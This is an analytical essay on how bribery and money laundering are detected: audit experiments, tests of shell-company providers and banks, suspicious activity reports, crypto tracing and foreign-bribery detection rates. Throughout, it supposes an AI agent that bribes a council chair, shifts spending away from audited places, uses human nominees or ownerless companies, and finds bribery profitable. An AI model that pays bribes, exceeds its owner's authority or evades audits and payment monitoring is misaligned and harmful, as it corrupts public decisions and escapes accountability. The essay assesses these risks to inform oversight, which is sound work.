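Bribes for public contracts are easier to see in principle, because a company will usually try to recover the bribe through the contract price. But the bribe can be as small as Odebrecht's one or two per cent of a project's cost. In Olken's data, the share of missing money had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points across villages, so measuring roads could not have revealed a 2 per cent bribe. Auditors would have a better chance of noticing that the tender was rigged.

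### Auditing decisions and the people who make them

A rigged tender is a corrupt decision, and auditors can find it without knowing whether anyone paid for it. That makes it a promising model for catching AI buyers. An auditor could draw permit decisions at random and check whether each applicant met the published criteria, whether the council overruled its own staff, and whether similar applicants got similar treatment. None of these checks depends on whether the payer was a person or a piece of software. (Software trained on past audits could help to choose the decisions, although the sample would then no longer be random.)

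*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig 2018) provides the best evidence on how well a higher risk of audit deters corruption, because the experiment it studies raised that risk for several kinds of official activity at once. In 2009 the Brazilian comptroller's office told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, giving them a 25 per cent audit risk for that year, compared with about 5 per cent elsewhere. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases fell by about 10 points. Public clinics did not improve, and patients still reported absent doctors and health posts closed during opening hours. Fraud in a cash benefit for poor families did not change either, but it was already rare, perhaps because neighbours can see who is poor and how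 many children they have.

Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons for the difference between purchasing and clinics. The first is that officials must document every step of a purchase, which makes irregularities fairly easy to prove, whereas a complaint about a closed clinic is a patient's word against a nurse's. The second is that a corrupt purchasing official risks prison and fines, while an absent nurse risks at most losing their job.

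By this standard, granting one kiosk permit under published rules is much like a purchase, while voting to change the rules is more like the clinic, because no document states how the chair ought to have voted. The chair can always say that moving to a single permit cuts red tape for small businesses. Auditing decisions should therefore help most with permits, licences and contracts, and much less with legislation. Even a plainly irregular permit would show only that something was wrong with the decision, and someone would still have to find the money.

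Auditors could instead draw officials at random and compare their wealth with their lawful income. This would also work no matter who had paid. None of these experiments tested it, but about a third of Cheung and colleagues' foreign bribery cases began with the official. The method is probably better at catching officials who take money for years, because a single payment of $20,000 could easily go unnoticed among a councillor's savings, loans and family gifts.

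### Where the corruption goes instead

Officials who expect an audit can also change the form of their corruption. Olken's auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but they didn't ask who had been hired. In the villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials became eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Only about 30 per cent of households had such work, so these are large changes. Favouritism is a more likely explanation than relatives being more reliable workers, because Olken found no similar gain for other well-connected villagers.

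The Brazilian evidence on whether audits displace corruption is mixed. Avis and colleagues found that earlier audits had not changed the mix of embezzlement, procurement fraud and inflated invoices, nor how towns divided their budgets. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, in *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption*, did find a shift. Audited municipalities employed more people in their water services, which became less efficient. This hiring resembles the jobs for relatives in Java. Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out that corruption moved from federal money to other funds, or from the year of high audit risk to a later one. *The Dark Side of the Contract* argues that the payers may move too, with suppliers leaving audited towns for places where officials are still willing to deal.

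Audits can make honest procedures less attractive. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found in *Distortion by Audit* that auditors in Chile ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions. An auction has more steps, so officials can get more wrong. Purchasing officers regarded the consequences of an infraction as severe, and after audits their organisations held fewer auctions. This shift is in the wrong direction, since corruption in Brazil was more common in purchases where officials could restrict competition than in open auctions. An audit of permit decisions would face the same problem. If auditors mainly count procedural faults, councils will learn to prefer the procedures that produce the fewest records.

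An AI buyer may be unusually good at this kind of adjustment. A human fixer usually has contacts in one town or ministry, while a company could run the same agent in fifty cities and let it concentrate on those where its spending brought results. Even without intending to evade auditors, an agent that shifts its budget towards whatever works would move away from closely audited places and contracts and towards favours that no auditor checks.

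### Who pays the auditor

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system in the Indian state of Gujarat where auditors mostly did not. Factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking and analysing the required samples at most of the plants, so at least some of the readings were probably invented.

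The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants in the same places. The auditors had reported particulate air pollution above the legal limit at 7 per cent of factories, but the engineers found it at 59 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

For a random half of the 473 factories, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers recheck a fifth of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Better recruitment doesn't explain the change, because the same auditors worked for both groups of factories at once and were more honest under the new terms. The measures were tested together, so their separate effects are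 unknown. Factories under the new terms also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most.

Italy made a similar change in local government when it stopped letting politicians choose their own auditors and began assigning auditors at random. The reform broke the ties between auditors and mayors, and Vannutelli concludes in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* that independent auditors improve how governments perform.

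The AI agent's logs may be the best record of what it paid and why, but the kiosk company will normally choose who reads them, as it chooses its internal auditors. A specialist firm that certified AI agents for the companies that deploy them would depend on those companies for its next contract. The Gujarat results suggest that its certificates would be worth little unless someone else assigned the firm, paid it and rechecked a sample of its work.

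### Whose fear of punishment matters

These experiments mostly measured deterrence rather than detection. Olken recorded how much less villages stole when they expected auditors, and Avis and colleagues recorded how much less corruption there was after an earlier audit. Neither figure is the share of schemes that auditors caught. If audits prevent corruption by frightening people, they might not deter an AI buyer that feels no fear.

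The objection is weaker than it looks, because the people who changed their behaviour in Indonesia and Brazil were officials, the ones who take the money. An AI buyer still needs someone to take its money, and an official who fears an audit has as much reason to refuse it from software as from a human. *Audits and Bureaucratic Corruption*, which follows the careers of 1.1 million senior municipal officials in Brazil, finds that audits interrupted careers below the level of mayor as well.

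A rough calculation with invented figures shows how this could protect a council even from a fearless payer. Suppose exposure would cost the chair $300,000 in lost earnings, fines and legal fees. At a 5 per cent risk of exposure, a chair who cares only about money would want at least $15,000 to take part. At 25 per cent the minimum would be $75,000, which is more than the kiosk agent can spend without approval. A richer buyer could pay that much. These percentages are the risk that this particular bribe is exposed, which an ordinary audit of the city's accounts would hardly affect.

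Payers can respond to penalties too, even when the penalty falls on a company. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once, and the factories in the experiment responded to the more accurate reports. An agent told to raise profit might treat an expected fine as one more cost, but only if it includes the fine in its calculations and estimates the risk correctly. If Brazilian mayors cut back on corruption because an audit corrected their beliefs about the risk, an audit might also have less effect on an agent that had already worked out the odds from published reports.

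Countries with clean governments may gain less from more auditing. In *Government Audits*, Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli (2023) reviewed studies with credible causal evidence and found benefits mainly in countries like Brazil, where the state is neither very weak nor very strong. They also used a threshold in federal audit rules to study American cities, and found that the additional audits had no effect on city finances. More of the same audits may therefore do little to stop AI systems from buying influence in American cities.

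Brazil's figures give a rough upper limit on how much random audits could detect. A town's normal risk of being audited was about 5 per cent a year, and each audit looked back three to four years. Auditors could therefore catch a corrupt purchase for about four years, and the chance of an audit in that time would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The real detection rate per purchase must be lower, because auditors inspect only some projects, look only at federal money and can't prove everything they suspect. For a vote bought with private money, the rate would be close to zero even with yearly audits, unless auditors also examined the council's decisions or the chair's finances.

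## Undercover tests of company agents and banks, and the record of payment monitoring

A bribe that doesn't touch public accounts still has to move from one private account to another. Know-your-customer checks and suspicious transaction reports are meant to catch that transfer, and governments require them of banks and, more recently, of the firms that set up companies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes the international rules, and nearly every country has put them into law. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) explains the rule that matters most for an AI system buying influence, which is that governments must be able to "look through" a company to the real individual who controls it.

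Researchers posing as customers wrote to thousands of firms to see whether they followed the rules in practice.

### Asking for a company without showing a passport

Corporate service providers are firms that set up companies for clients, often within days and for no more than a few thousand dollars. In a project called Global Shell Games, political scientists emailed thousands of these firms, in two rounds ten years apart, to see whether they would sell a company without checking who was buying it. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of both rounds.

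In the first round, the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants from different countries. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit his legal liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need. In 2010–11 the researchers made 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 providers in more than 170 jurisdictions. In 2020–21 they made about 5,400 more, using a new list of providers.

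Findley and colleagues counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider wanted an authenticated copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport. They counted it as partly compliant if an ordinary copy was enough, and as non-compliant if the provider would form the company without any identification.

| Outcome, as a share of all approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
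| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Fully compliant | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partly compliant | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Non-compliant | 8.7% | 10% |

(The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.) Among the providers who replied in the first round, 22 per cent wanted no identification.

The results seem to have got slightly worse, but Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into the change. They searched for providers more thoroughly the second time, which may have brought in more firms that never answer foreigners, and some providers had closed and others had opened between the two tests. The safer conclusion is that ten years of new rules on company ownership produced no visible improvement.

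Some providers that offered by email to set up a company may still have asked for documents before doing so. But a customer needs only one willing provider. If one approach in ten succeeds, a customer will need ten attempts on average to find one. Sending ten emails is little work for a person and almost none for an AI agent.

### Customers who should have looked suspicious

FATF tells firms to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking riskier customers more strictly. To test this, the researchers varied who was asking. The low-risk customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption. A riskier one came from a country known for corruption and said he worked in government procurement, which should raise suspicion of bribery.

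*The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's summary of the first round, reports that providers outside the United States offered a company without identification in 8.7 per cent of approaches from the harmless customer and 8.9 per cent of those from the procurement official. The official got fewer replies, 46 per cent against 55 per cent, so some providers may have screened him out by ignoring him. But among providers that replied, 19 per cent asked him for no identification, compared with 16 per cent for the harmless customer. Only hints of a link to terrorism clearly reduced the offers, to 5.4 per cent.

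Reminding providers of FATF's rules made almost no difference. In the United States, mentioning that the tax authority enforces disclosure cut offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, which suggests that providers care more about an agency that might punish them. The share of offers without identification also fell, to 6 per cent, when the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

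FATF's grades of each country's rules were a poor guide to what providers there did. Allred and colleagues compared the two and found that the grade for identifying company owners explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in providers' behaviour, and the grades for customer checks explained almost none. Providers in tax havens, which rich countries often accuse of laxity, were stricter than providers in rich countries.

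### What banks asked for

A shell company is of limited use for paying people until it has a bank account. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, legally set up a dozen companies and sent more than 15,000 emails asking 5,000 banks around the world to open accounts for them. Some of the companies came from places that should have signalled a high risk of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. The researchers also varied each company's stated revenue.

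Banks treated risky and harmless companies much the same, both in offering accounts and in asking who owned them. In the abstract accompanying their data, Findley and colleagues call the banks "moderately responsive to risk" but describe the effects as small. Larger company revenues made no difference, which fits poorly with the theory that banks knowingly overlook risk in lucrative customers.

Most banks didn't reply. In a 2021 draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman put the response rate at 22.7 per cent, about what they had expected after sending banks a harmless enquiry beforehand. About a third of the replies asking for identification didn't specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. A bank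 that doesn't specify this can check a passport correctly and still learn only the name of the person who filled in the form.

The researchers' explanation is that bank staff follow a script, working through the same checklist for every new company instead of making the finer judgements that FATF wants. Findley and colleagues quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, as saying in 2019 that preventive measures at banks had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a "tick-box process".

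A script can help or hinder an AI buyer. The kiosk company would pass any version of it honestly, because it is a real business with a human owner who can show a passport. Even a flawless know-your-customer check would establish whose company it is, which helps with attribution later, but would not tell the bank that software chooses where the money goes. If a bank demands a verified passport from everyone, an AI system with no company behind it is stuck, even if nobody at the bank suspects anything. It would have to recruit a person to stand in for it or forge an identity, which is a real concern (the US Treasury warned banks about deepfakes in November 2024).

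Such stand-ins are common in human crime. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman 2022) describes how criminals abuse nominees, people who act for whoever really controls a shell company. An investigator who finds a nominee normally hopes to learn who gave the instructions. A nominee who had worked for an AI system might know only an email address and might believe that a human was behind it. But the nominee could still talk to investigators, as any human accomplice could.

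### How a payment becomes a report

Banks must monitor accounts after opening them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) when they must report transactions. A bank must file a report on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, unless it knows of a reasonable explanation.

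Software usually picks out the unusual payments. An employee then looks at the account and either closes the alert or writes a suspicious transaction report, known in the United States as a suspicious activity report. US reports go into a database run by FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. Nobody is obliged to investigate a report, and it may stay there until someone searches for a name it contains.

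Suppose the kiosk agent pays $20,000 to a consultant who is a friend of the committee's chair. Money-laundering controls mainly look for the proceeds of earlier crimes, but the company earned this money by selling food. The bank could still find the payment unusual for the company, though an invoice for advice on permits might well satisfy it. If the agent hires freelancers every week, a payment to another one may not trigger an alert.

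The recipient's bank has a better chance of catching the payment. International rules require extra checks on people in prominent public positions and their close associates. But a city councillor may not count as prominent, and the bank may not know who the chair's friends are. Its best clue would probably be an unexplained $20,000 payment to someone who rarely receives such sums.

### How many reports, and how much use

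FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports from banks and other firms in one year, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. In the UK, firms filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The best American evidence on what happens next comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7 per cent of their new investigations started from a filing in this system, nine in ten of them from a suspicious activity report. Yet 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened had at least one filing linked to the main subject. The database therefore seems much more useful for looking up people already under suspicion than for finding new suspects.

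The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the system, treats the falling share of investigations that begin with a filing as evidence that the reports are losing value, but this ignores their use as an archive. Still, the 88.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it includes routine reports of cash transactions, which are on file for many people who handle cash. Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023, according to a GAO finding cited in Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

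Corruption makes up a very small part of this work. FinCEN links 27.4 per cent of the FBI's active public corruption investigations to suspicious activity or cash reports, compared with 47.6 per cent in its programme against organised drug crime. The subjects of the corruption investigations appeared in 1,990 suspicious activity reports, or about one in every 2,400 filed that year. FinCEN doesn't say how many of these investigations began with a report. Only six foreign bribery cases are known to have begun with such a report.

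It is hard to tell whether the reports are worth the effort. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. In FinCEN's latest survey, 91 per cent of respondents who search the database called the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But only about 1,400 people responded, and FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit what the survey can show.

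The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* found that suspicious activity reports helped the authorities deny suspects £230.4 million in the financial year ending in 2023, 36 per cent of the value of all assets denied that year. British firms can also ask for consent before they carry out a suspicious transaction, which is one of the few controls described so far that could stop a bribe before it arrives. The authorities take an average of 2.8 days to answer, and such requests kept a record £382.6 million from suspects in 2024–25.

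But banks submit about 85 per cent of British reports and accountants well under 1 per cent, according to the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report*. Paley's *SAR struck* calls "professional enablers" glaringly underrepresented. These are professionals, such as lawyers and company agents, whose services criminals can use to hide money. Their low share of reports matters because they often know more than the bank about why a company exists and who gives its orders.

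### How much criminal money the authorities take

The usual way to judge the whole system is to compare the money authorities confiscate from criminals with the money criminals make. According to a working paper by the Cypriot presidency of the EU Council, cited in Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*, organised crime in the EU makes at least €139 billion a year, and authorities confiscate less than 2 per cent of it.

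Europol, the EU's police agency, gave a slightly higher estimate, with seizures at between 2.2 and 4.4 per cent of criminal revenues, according to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*. The figures differ partly because they count different things. Seizure is temporary, while confiscation is permanent and usually needs a court order, so some seized money goes back to its owners.

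ICIJ's *Money laundering criminals are adapting to new technology* reports that EU seizures rose from about €2.4 billion a year in the early 2010s to €4.1 billion in 2020 and 2021. The share of criminal assets seized may not have risen, because an older estimate in the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen* also works out at about 2.2 per cent.

All these percentages are calculated from uncertain estimates of criminal proceeds. Europol acknowledges that nobody has fully reliable data on those proceeds, and its own estimate for just nine criminal markets ranges from €92 billion to €188 billion. It also describes those sums as profits in one sentence and compares seizures with revenues in the next. Profits and revenues differ greatly for a drug dealer, who spends much of the revenue on stock and wages that police can no longer recover.

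More importantly, none of these figures measures how often schemes are detected. Police may uncover a scheme but recover nothing because the money has gone, or recover a large sum from one scheme and miss many others. The estimates also cover markets such as drugs and fraud, where criminals have large sums to launder, whereas a bribe from a food company is a small sum of legally earned money. We should therefore not use "2 per cent" in an estimate for AI buyers. The evidence on payment monitoring does support a low chance, probably no more than a few per cent, that a single payment of this kind would start an investigation. Bank records become much more useful if someone else reports the scheme.

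### What a public ledger shows

Cryptocurrency payments, unlike bank payments, are public but don't show names. An investigator can follow money from address to address years later without a court order, and software can help group addresses that seem to have the same owner. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, report that AI can help analyse transactions, though most existing techniques are simple and work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data.

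The trail usually becomes useful when it reaches a business that has checked its customers' identities, such as an exchange that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Europol, quoted by the trade site BeInCrypto, says better techniques have helped investigators identify the people behind suspicious transactions, and that police in many EU countries have seen illicit funds end up on trading platforms.

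The name may be missing from the start, because anyone can create a blockchain account without registering. It may also be lost later, when money passes through an automated service that keeps no customer files. Members of Congress disagreed in 2026 about how far the law should reach into such services. *Law enforcement, banks warn of money laundering gaps* (Medina, 2026) reported in June that groups representing police chiefs, sheriffs and prosecutors feared the proposed Clarity Act would exempt some decentralised services from oversight. The bill's supporters say it gives police new tools, and a policy director at Coinbase, a large exchange, said the alleged loophole "does not exist".

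If the kiosk agent paid the chair in cryptocurrency, the chair would normally have to change the $20,000 into ordinary money through a business that knows the chair's name in order to spend it. Investigators might well identify the chair first, and could then trace the payment backwards. They would also find the kiosk company if it had bought the cryptocurrency through its own account at an exchange. But if an AI system had earned or stolen the money on the blockchain itself, the trail might end at an address that no human controls, and the authorities would know about the bribe without being able to establish who was responsible.

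### Companies with nobody in charge

FATF's rule assumes that there is a person behind every company. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that this need not be true. American law lets the founders of a limited liability company write most of its internal rules. In his view, a founder could therefore bind the company to follow a piece of software's decisions and then leave it with no members. The company could still own property and sign contracts, and the software would in effect have a legal identity.

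Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, later argued that such companies would flourish first in crime, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. A legal identity would also help the software hide that it is software. LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent this, because jurisdictions compete for the fees that companies pay, companies can move between them easily, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register.

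Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer reply that legislators never intended this and that courts would be unlikely to read the law that way. The model statute that a number of American states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days in a row without a member, so Bayern's argument depends partly on whether a founder can override that rule. Even if a company with nobody in it could exist in law, it might struggle to pay anyone through a bank, because an application for an American tax number must normally name a responsible individual and a diligent bank will ask for one too. This objection is weaker against LoPucki's point about hidden control, because a person can be named on every form and still do whatever the software recommends.

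Under Delaware's proposed trial scheme, some companies run by AI agents would register as AI-run, which would give investigators a place to start. LoPucki, however, was worried about the companies that don't disclose that AI runs them.

### Ownership registers

Many governments have tried to expose hidden control of companies with registers of beneficial owners. The American register was due to open in early 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies still have to report. An American kiosk company would therefore not have to report its owners to FinCEN.

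The EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement for public access to ownership registers in 2022, as ICIJ notes. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners who investigate financial crime, and gave member states until July 2026 to put this into national law. Authorities and banks had access throughout, so the ruling mainly affected outsiders who browse the registers for suspicious connections. Those outsiders are the people most likely to notice a link between a councillor's friend and a company that nobody is investigating yet.

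The UK has kept its register public, but for years it accepted whatever people typed in. Findley and colleagues found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025 the UK began to require new directors and owners to prove their identity, with a transition period for existing ones. This should get rid of entries like that one, but it doesn't establish that the person who proves their identity controls the company. The researchers found the same gap in the banks' replies.

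Even a perfect register or know-your-customer check would identify the kiosk company's owner but not the AI agent. The register would also need to record whether software has authority to spend the company's money and who can switch it off. None of the three systems collects this information.

### Identifying agents when they pay

Payment firms have begun to identify AI agents because online shops want to know whether the software at their checkout is a customer's assistant or a fraudster's bot. In 2025 Mastercard introduced a scheme that registers agents and gives them their own payment credentials, and Visa published a protocol that lets shops verify agents. In Google's protocol, from the same year, the user signs a digital "mandate" stating what the agent may buy.

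A mandate of this kind could be valuable evidence of what an AI buyer's principal asked for. It might show whether the kiosk company's owner had authorised a payment to a consultant or only the purchase of napkins. It would be better evidence than the owner's recollection, and harder to alter than a log on the company's computers.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank in December 2026, points out that UK payment rules assume a human decision-maker. In its example, a small business's AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice because of instructions hidden in the text. The owner gave the agent general authority to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment. The rules on reimbursing people who are tricked into paying may not help either, because the fraudster deceived software. RUSI distinguishes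 permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts from wider freedom to choose who gets the money. If banks recorded which of these each agent had, they could more closely watch the agents with wider freedom, which would include any agent able to bribe a stranger.

Banks have a motive to do this, since they may have to bear the losses when an agent pays the wrong person. That motive is weaker for bribes, because the money reaches the intended recipient and no customer complains. Cryptocurrency also creates pressure in the other direction. Allen and colleagues say it appeals to agents partly because it avoids the "human-ownership model" of traditional finance, although they also warn that combining cryptocurrency with AI agents could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents".

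The existing schemes were built for shopping and wouldn't cover a bank transfer to a consultant. They label an agent only if whoever runs it signs up. If the kiosk agent logs in to the company's bank with an employee's password, the bank will record the employee as the payer.

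## Foreign bribery cases: how they were found and what share is caught

Only six of the 427 foreign bribery cases that ended in a sanction between February 1999 and June 2014 began with a suspicious transaction report. Far more came to light because the company that had paid the bribe told the authorities. These figures come from a study by the OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly rich countries that oversees a treaty against bribing foreign officials. The treaty took effect in February 1999.

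| How the authorities learned of the case | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The company or person reported itself | 31% |
| Police, customs and other law enforcement | 13% |
| Requests for help between countries' investigators | 13% |
| Media | 5% |
| Whistleblowers who went to the authorities | 2% |
| Other known sources | 7% |
| Unknown | 29% |

The OECD counted each sanctioned person or company as a case, so a scheme with ten sanctioned defendants counted as ten cases. American cases also dominate the figures. The United States had punished people or companies for 128 separate schemes and Germany for 26, while no other country had reached 12.

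Self-reports make up 44 per cent of the cases with a known source. Some of these companies may have confessed because they expected a journalist or a former employee to expose them, so the figure shows who told the authorities, not necessarily what started the case. Tax officials and embassy staff, who often come across signs of bribery in their work, were the source of one case each.

### How companies discovered their own bribes

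The OECD had information on 137 cases in which a company reported itself. The company's internal auditors had found the bribery in 31 per cent of them. Another 28 per cent emerged when a buyer inspected the company before a merger or takeover. Whistleblowers had alerted the company in 17 per cent.

Whistleblowers therefore played a part in 7 or 8 per cent of all the cases, more than the 2 per cent shown in the table. That share includes about 23 of the 137 cases (17 per cent), plus roughly nine that began when someone went straight to the authorities. In one case, an employee sued after losing their job for refusing to take part in the scheme. In another, internal auditors recommended that the company confess, the chief executive did not respond, and somebody leaked the story to the press.

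In Cheung and colleagues' sample, which reaches back to the 1970s, companies and whistleblowers together revealed only about a fifth of cases. The OECD's cases are newer, and most of the schemes were punished in a country that is more lenient with companies that confess. Depending on which sample is more representative, people and controls on the payer's side exposed between a fifth and a little under half of the cases whose origin is known.

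### What the caught schemes had in common

Three quarters of the OECD's cases involved an intermediary, usually a local sales agent or a company used to pass on the money. The average bribe was 34.5 per cent of the profit and 10.9 per cent of the value of the deal. The second figure is far above the median of 2.6 per cent in Cheung and colleagues' sample, partly because a few very large bribes can pull up an average. In 57 per cent of cases the payer wanted a public contract.

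Managers paid or approved the bribe in 41 per cent of cases and the chief executive was involved in another 12 per cent, which the OECD takes as proof that "rogue employees" are a myth. For American cases, Global Anticorruption Blog's *Should FCPA Sanctions Be Nine Times Larger?* instead blames most violations at large firms on "bad decisions by lower-level employees". Both may be describing the same middle managers. Either way, at least one person at the company knew about the bribe and could have told someone. An AI agent that decided by itself to pay a bribe would be a true rogue employee, because nobody else at the company would need to know.

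Only 4 per cent of the sanctioned companies had fewer than 250 employees, although the OECD could not establish the size of another 36 per cent. Small companies do less business abroad, so they have fewer chances to bribe foreign officials. But they also seldom have internal auditors, and they are less likely to attract a buyer whose lawyers would examine the business. The kiosk company probably has no audit department, so it would lack the control that uncovered the most self-reported cases.

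In cases that ended in 2013, the sanction came an average of 7.3 years after the last criminal act, up from about two years in 1999. In that time, a company could have replaced its AI agent several times and deleted the logs. Investigators would know that the company's account had paid an official, but they might be unable to find out what anyone had told the agent to do.

By the end of 2024, according to the OECD, countries in the treaty had convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings, and had imposed 201 further sanctions through civil or administrative proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 countries had never reported a sanction for foreign bribery. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024.

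### Estimating the bribes nobody found

Even a longer list of sanctions leaves out the companies that were never caught. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017) estimated how many there were by looking for companies that resembled those the authorities had caught.

Karpoff and colleagues started with all 143 cases that American authorities brought against listed companies between 1978 and May 2013 under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. This 1977 law forbids companies to pay foreign officials for business. They then gathered financial data on 6,857 companies that had foreign sales at some point between 1975 and 2010. The authorities had caught 108 of these companies.

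Next they fitted a statistical model that scores each company in each year by how closely it resembles the 108 companies during the years when those companies were paying bribes. Scores are higher for companies that are large, spend heavily on research, operate in many regions, or sell in countries and industries known for corruption.

Karpoff and colleagues classed a company as a briber if its score stayed above a threshold for five years in a row, because the typical scheme in their sample lasted five years. A threshold low enough to include all 108 known bribers would also have included about nine in ten of the other companies. A higher threshold would have included fewer of the other companies but missed some known bribers. The researchers weighted these two kinds of error equally and chose the threshold with the best combined result.

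| | Caught | Not caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 100 | 1,467 | 1,567 |
| Below the threshold | 8 | 5,282 | 5,290 |
| Total | 108 | 6,749 | 6,857 |

They concluded that 1,567 of the 6,857 companies, or 22.9 per cent, had run a bribery scheme at least once. Since the authorities had caught 100 of those 1,567, the chance of being caught was

100 / 1,567 = 6.4 per cent

### How far to trust the 6.4 per cent

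The result depends on the 1,467 companies that scored high and never faced a case. Karpoff and colleagues treated these companies as innocent and wrongly flagged when they set the threshold, but counted all of them as guilty when they calculated the share caught. They describe the presumption of innocence as temporary and show that other ways of setting the threshold don't change the result much, but those tests don't measure how many of the 1,467 paid bribes. If only half did, the authorities caught 12 per cent of bribers, and if all of them did, along with a tenth of the companies below the threshold, the authorities caught about 5 per cent.

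The counts alone are consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 1.6 to 100 per cent. The rate would be 1.6 per cent if every company with foreign sales had bribed someone, and 100 per cent if only the companies that were caught had done so. The assumption that companies with similar figures behave similarly narrows this range, but the Global Anticorruption Blog post calls that assumption "almost certainly not true". Its author still thinks the real rate is nearer to 6 per cent than to 60.

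Another problem is that if prosecutors prefer to pursue big multinationals, a high score may show that a company is an attractive target rather than a corrupt one. Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge this. They report that their model also flagged 43 of 45 companies that faced new cases between May 2013 and December 2016. This is a good result, but it shows that the model can predict which companies get caught, and there was more doubt about whether it can identify corrupt companies that don't.

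An amnesty in the 1970s provides a rough check on the model's estimate of 22.9 per cent. Before the 1977 law, American regulators encouraged companies to investigate themselves and disclose questionable payments. According to Karpoff and colleagues, more than 400 did so, including 100 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. That is 20 per cent, close to the model's figure. The comparison is loose, because the Fortune 500 were larger than most companies in the sample and some guilty companies presumably kept quiet. Still, with so many disclosures, it is hard to believe that foreign bribery was confined to the few companies that authorities later caught.

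### Per year or per scheme

The 6.4 per cent figure appears in both the draft that the Global Anticorruption Blog discussed and the latest version, from April 2017. In an online summary of the paper, Karpoff and colleagues call it the chance of getting caught "in any given year". Their calculation doesn't support this, because it counts each company once over 36 years, however many schemes the company ran, and records whether it ever faced a case. If 6.4 per cent were a yearly risk, the authorities would catch 28 per cent of five-year schemes.

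The figure is roughly a rate per scheme, if a scheme means a company's bribery over several years. It is a poor guide to the chance of catching a single payment. Karpoff and colleagues looked for long-running bribery because American authorities say they concentrate on it, so a company that pays one bribe and stops should be less likely to face a case.

The 6.4 per cent figure probably understates detection among the companies it covers. It counts only cases brought by American authorities, so a scheme that a newspaper exposed or a foreign court punished counts as uncaught if the Americans brought no case. It also misses companies that were caught later. If all 43 companies that the model flagged in the newer cases were among the 1,467, the rate would rise to about 9 per cent. The period also includes decades in which the United States hardly enforced the law. Until 2006 the authorities typically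 brought one case a year against a listed company, but in 2010 they brought 22.

Even so, the risk seems too small to outweigh the profits. Karpoff and colleagues put the expected value of a bribe at

gain − bribe − (chance of being caught × cost of being caught)

Using the average values, the expected net gain from a bribe is 3.25 − 0.58 − (0.064 × 5.06), or 2.35 per cent of the company's market value. The chance of being caught would have to rise from 6.4 to 52.8 per cent for that gain to fall to zero. An AI agent ordered to raise profit would conclude from these averages that bribery was a good investment.

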